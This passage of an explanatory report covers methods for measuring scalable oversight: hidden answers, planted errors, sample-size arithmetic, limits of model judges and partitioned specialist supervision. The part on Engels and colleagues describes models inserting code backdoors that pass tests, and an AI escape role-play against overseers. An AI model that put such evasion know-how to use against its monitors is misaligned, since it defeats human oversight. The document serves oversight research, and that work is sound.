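Research completed after the policy's training data ended is another source of hidden answers. A developer could ask the policy how many ovens Brazilian bakeries buy each year, then compare its estimate with a trade survey published after that date. The policy cannot have memorised the survey, so a good estimate is evidence that it can do new work. But the survey may be wrong, and people only finish studies of questions they find worthwhile and manageable.

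Early drafts can also get into the training data. Suppose a policy correctly predicts 93 of 150 findings, or 62 per cent, where guessing would get half. If 30 of the findings had appeared in those drafts and the policy got all 30 right, it predicted only 63 of the other 120 correctly, or 52.5 per cent.

Developers can score a policy's answers against outcomes such as sales figures and election results without anyone judging the answers. They can therefore test whether the policy beats the best experts, which they could not do with an answer key written by those experts. However, outcomes depend on luck as well as judgement. If ventures recommended by experts succeed 50 per cent of the time and those recommended by the policy 55 per cent, a developer would need about 1,560 ventures of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The results may also take years, by which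 time the developer will probably have replaced the policy.

### Planted errors

A developer can also create a test case with a known answer by planting errors in good work, as Saunders and colleagues did with summaries. The developer takes a sound memo, changes the import duty or drops a cost from the total, and gives it to a judge who doesn't know what changed. The share of planted errors the judge misses estimates how often the judge would accept similar mistakes from the policy.

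Models can plant the errors too. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had one model insert a backdoor, or hidden fault, into a computer program. The altered program had to pass its original tests but give a wrong output for an input the model chose. Another model then looked for anything suspicious. More capable models produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no more likely to escape notice. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person.

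This kind of test covers only the errors that somebody thought to plant. A judge may catch every altered duty in the memos and still miss a mistaken assumption that it shares with the person who altered them.

### One protocol with numbers

Suppose the developer collects 400 questions about the tariff class of new kitchen equipment, and customs authorities decided all of them after the policy's training data ended. One group of students answers them alone and gets 55 per cent right. Another group uses the oversight method and gets 70 per cent. Customs specialists get 85 per cent and the trained policy gets 90. During training, students using the method judged the policy's answers to other questions.

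| Comparison | What a real difference would show | Questions needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the method (70%) and alone (55%) | The method improves the judges | About 160 |
| Policy (90%) and students alone (55%) | The policy exceeds its demonstrators, if such students wrote its training examples | About 20 |
| Policy (90%) and students with the method (70%) | The policy exceeds its judges at the task | About 60 |
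| Policy (90%) and specialists (85%) | The policy exceeds the experts | About 680 |

The last column gives the number of questions needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, it is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This formula assumes that the two groups answer different questions. With 100 questions per group, the margin of error on the five-point lead would be about nine points. If the policy's true lead were only two points, the developer would need about 4,700 questions per group. Fewer questions are enough if both groups answer the same ones, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. If the policy alone is right on 9 per cent of the questions and the specialists alone are right on 4 per cent, about 400 questions would be enough to detect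 the policy's lead.

The comparison with specialists makes sense only because the customs authorities, and not the specialists themselves, supplied the answers.

None of these scores shows whether the policy's work has become too hard for its judges to evaluate. To find out, the developer can ask students using the method to accept or reject the policy's answers. If they accept wrong answers as often as right ones, they can no longer evaluate the policy's work, and their verdicts cannot improve it further. The protocol also needs a policy trained on random rewards as a control.

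Carro and colleagues measured the benefit of a method differently. They asked the same people for an answer before and after reading a debate, so differences between groups could not explain the change.

### Why cheap verdicts save few labels

Careful expert labels are expensive, but a developer can usually afford some. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people could often understand what a model did if they spent enough time on it, and that the practical difficulty is spending that time on every output. It would be convenient to have experts label a few hundred outputs carefully and a model judge thousands more.

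Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, its verdicts can at best halve the number of true labels needed for a given precision, however many verdicts the developer collects.

The developer first averages the judge's verdicts over the large set. Comparing verdicts with true labels on the small set then shows how much the judge overrates or underrates the model, and the developer corrects the average by that amount. The correction is itself uncertain, because it comes from few labels. With the best weighting of the two sources, the verdicts are worth multiplying the number of true labels by at most

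1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method using the same data can do better.

Suppose a policy gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. The judge is also correct 90 per cent of the time, so it accepts 810 of the right answers and rejects the other 90. It also rejects 90 of the 100 wrong ones, so half of its 180 rejections are mistakes.

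If a judge is no more accurate than the policy, at most half of its rejections are correct. The policy made 100 mistakes, so the judge makes at least 100 too. Each wrong answer the judge rejects is one mistake avoided, so it must also reject at least one right answer to bring its total back to 100.

For right-or-wrong verdicts, ρ² is the product of two differences. The first is the share of rejected answers that are wrong minus the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It is at most 0.5, because at least half of the rejected answers are right. The second is the rejection rate for wrong answers minus the rejection rate for right answers, which is at most 1. So ρ² is at most 0.5, and the multiplier is at most 2.

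In the example, ρ² is (0.50 − 0.01) × (0.90 − 0.10), or about 0.39, which gives a multiplier of 1.64. To measure the policy's accuracy to within two percentage points, the developer would need about 860 true labels without the judge and 530 with it. The judge would save few labels here, even though it would provide a strong training signal, accepting right answers 80 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

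The proof assumes that the developer draws the labelled answers at random, wants an unbiased estimate, and has a judge that is right at least half the time but no more often than the policy. The limit loosens if the judge is right more often than the policy. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the policy could cut the labels needed to a quarter. The limit therefore may not apply to tasks that are much easier to check than to do, or to judges with plenty of specialised training data.

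In tests on MMLU and on a benchmark of chatbot replies, right-or-wrong verdicts from model judges reduced the number of labels needed by less than half, unless a leading model judged a much weaker one. The theorem also applies to human judges, so verdicts from students who are less accurate than the policy would save few expert labels.

Ranking models only by a judge's verdicts can put a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and marks the wrong answer as correct on the other 20. Models A and B both get the 80 right, but A gets only 5 of the other 20 right, while B gets 15. The judge gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85, although A's true score is 85 and B's is 95.

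### As the gap widens

Measuring how quickly oversight gets worse as the policy improves requires more than a test with one judge and one policy. Engels and colleagues studied this with four games between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it: the backdoor task, debate, the party game Mafia (in which villagers look for a hidden killer), and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from the company that built it.

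One study rated each model as an overseer and as an opponent on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the opponent's rating is D points higher, the overseer wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)). The overseer therefore wins half the time at equal ratings and one game in eleven at a 400-point disadvantage. The study compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by public votes on chatbot replies. In the backdoor task, general ability raised a model's rating more as an opponent than as an overseer. In most of the debate tests, more capable models were better judges but were no harder to judge as debaters.

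From these trends, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates were 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for backdoors and 9.4 for the escape role-play, and they generally fell further as the gap grew. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

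These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose overseers and opponents improve at the same rate, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game against an opponent of equal general ability. It wins half the time against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability. With one model in between, each of the two checks succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With two models in between, all three checks succeed only 56 per cent of the time, because each added check can also fail.

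The percentages are rough because the researchers told models to misbehave instead of studying models that had learned to, and because the calculation assumes that checks fail independently and that the trends continue. A developer could still use the approach to test a training method with judges of several strengths. If PGR falls steadily as the judge gets weaker, a good result at a small gap between judge and model is little reassurance about a large one.

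### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions need several specialists because none of them can answer the whole question alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy when each specialist can only reject an answer. A cardiologist, for example, may know that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have.

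Suppose a company's launch in Brazil failed for one of four reasons: tariffs, certification, price or repairs. The developer picks one reason at random and asks a specialist in that field whether it was the cause. A customs lawyer might rule out tariffs without knowing the real cause. A policy that names the real cause never names the one the specialist ruled out. A policy that is wrong names it a third of the time, because it is equally likely to be any of the three wrong reasons. If the policy avoids the ruled-out answer in a share q of cases and there are K possible answers, its accuracy is

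A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four reasons and q at 93 per cent, accuracy is 3 × 0.93 − 2, or 79 per cent.

A rejection gives less information than a correct answer, so the developer needs more of them. Matching the precision of n correct labels takes n × [1 + (K − 2)/A] rejections, where K is the number of options and A is the policy's accuracy. That is 3.5 times as many with four options and a policy that is right 80 per cent of the time, and 71 times as many with sixteen options and a policy that is right 20 per cent of the time.

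Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from answer keys, so no specialists took part. On a benchmark of difficult exam questions, the accuracy estimated from rejections averaged 75.7 per cent, compared with 78.0 per cent from the full key. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from sixteen industries, the estimates varied widely between runs. The researchers also used rejections to choose between designs for AI agents, and the chosen designs beat hand-made ones on three benchmarks.

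The method needs a fixed list of options with exactly one right answer, and specialists who are reliable in their own field. A real launch may fail for several reasons at once, and nobody can list every recommendation a memo might contain.

### Why people are not just weaker models

Experiments with two models use the weaker one to stand in for a person and the stronger one to stand in for a superhuman policy. This comparison may be too optimistic. Two language models usually learn from similar text, so the weaker one may recognise many of the stronger one's mistakes that a person might miss. For instance, Bowkis and colleagues note that models can identify who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test could reveal its purpose to the model through details that no human reviewer would check. A smaller model reviewing the test might notice those details.

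The comparison can also be too pessimistic. A consultant can spend a week on a memo, phone a bakery in São Paulo or ask a colleague about tax, while a weak model in a typical experiment has only the text and a few minutes of computation.

A single measure of ability also hides how the gap between policy and judge varies from skill to skill. The policy may know far more tax law than the consultant and still misjudge what bakers want. And in nearly all these tests, the stronger side's advantage is knowledge that some people already have. A superhuman policy might rely on ideas that nobody has had, and researchers cannot easily build a test around those. They can at least repeat a test with people as judges, and with models from different developers, to see which results depend on the choice of stand-in.

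### When the experts disagree

Expert scores depend on which experts take part. *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts graded models on business decisions, acknowledges that another group of experts would have given different scores. Researchers also lose access to the original experts over time, so they cannot easily add newer models without repeating the whole study.

When a panel of experts is divided, a developer can measure them against one another. Suppose six consultants each choose the better memo in many pairs. The developer compares each consultant's choices with the majority view of the other five, then compares the policy's choices with the same majorities. If consultants match the majority 74 per cent of the time and the policy matches it 80 per cent of the time, the policy predicts the shared view better than a typical consultant does, though that view may still be wrong.

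The consultants should record their choices before discussing them. Carro and colleagues had panels of similar judges deliberate, and judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

It also helps to ask what the disagreement is about. If two consultants disagree about how many ovens bakeries will buy, a survey or later sales may show who was closer. But there may be no correct answer for the policy to find if they disagree about how much risk the oven maker should accept. The company can choose a level of risk, and the consultants can then judge whether the memo's advice suits that level.
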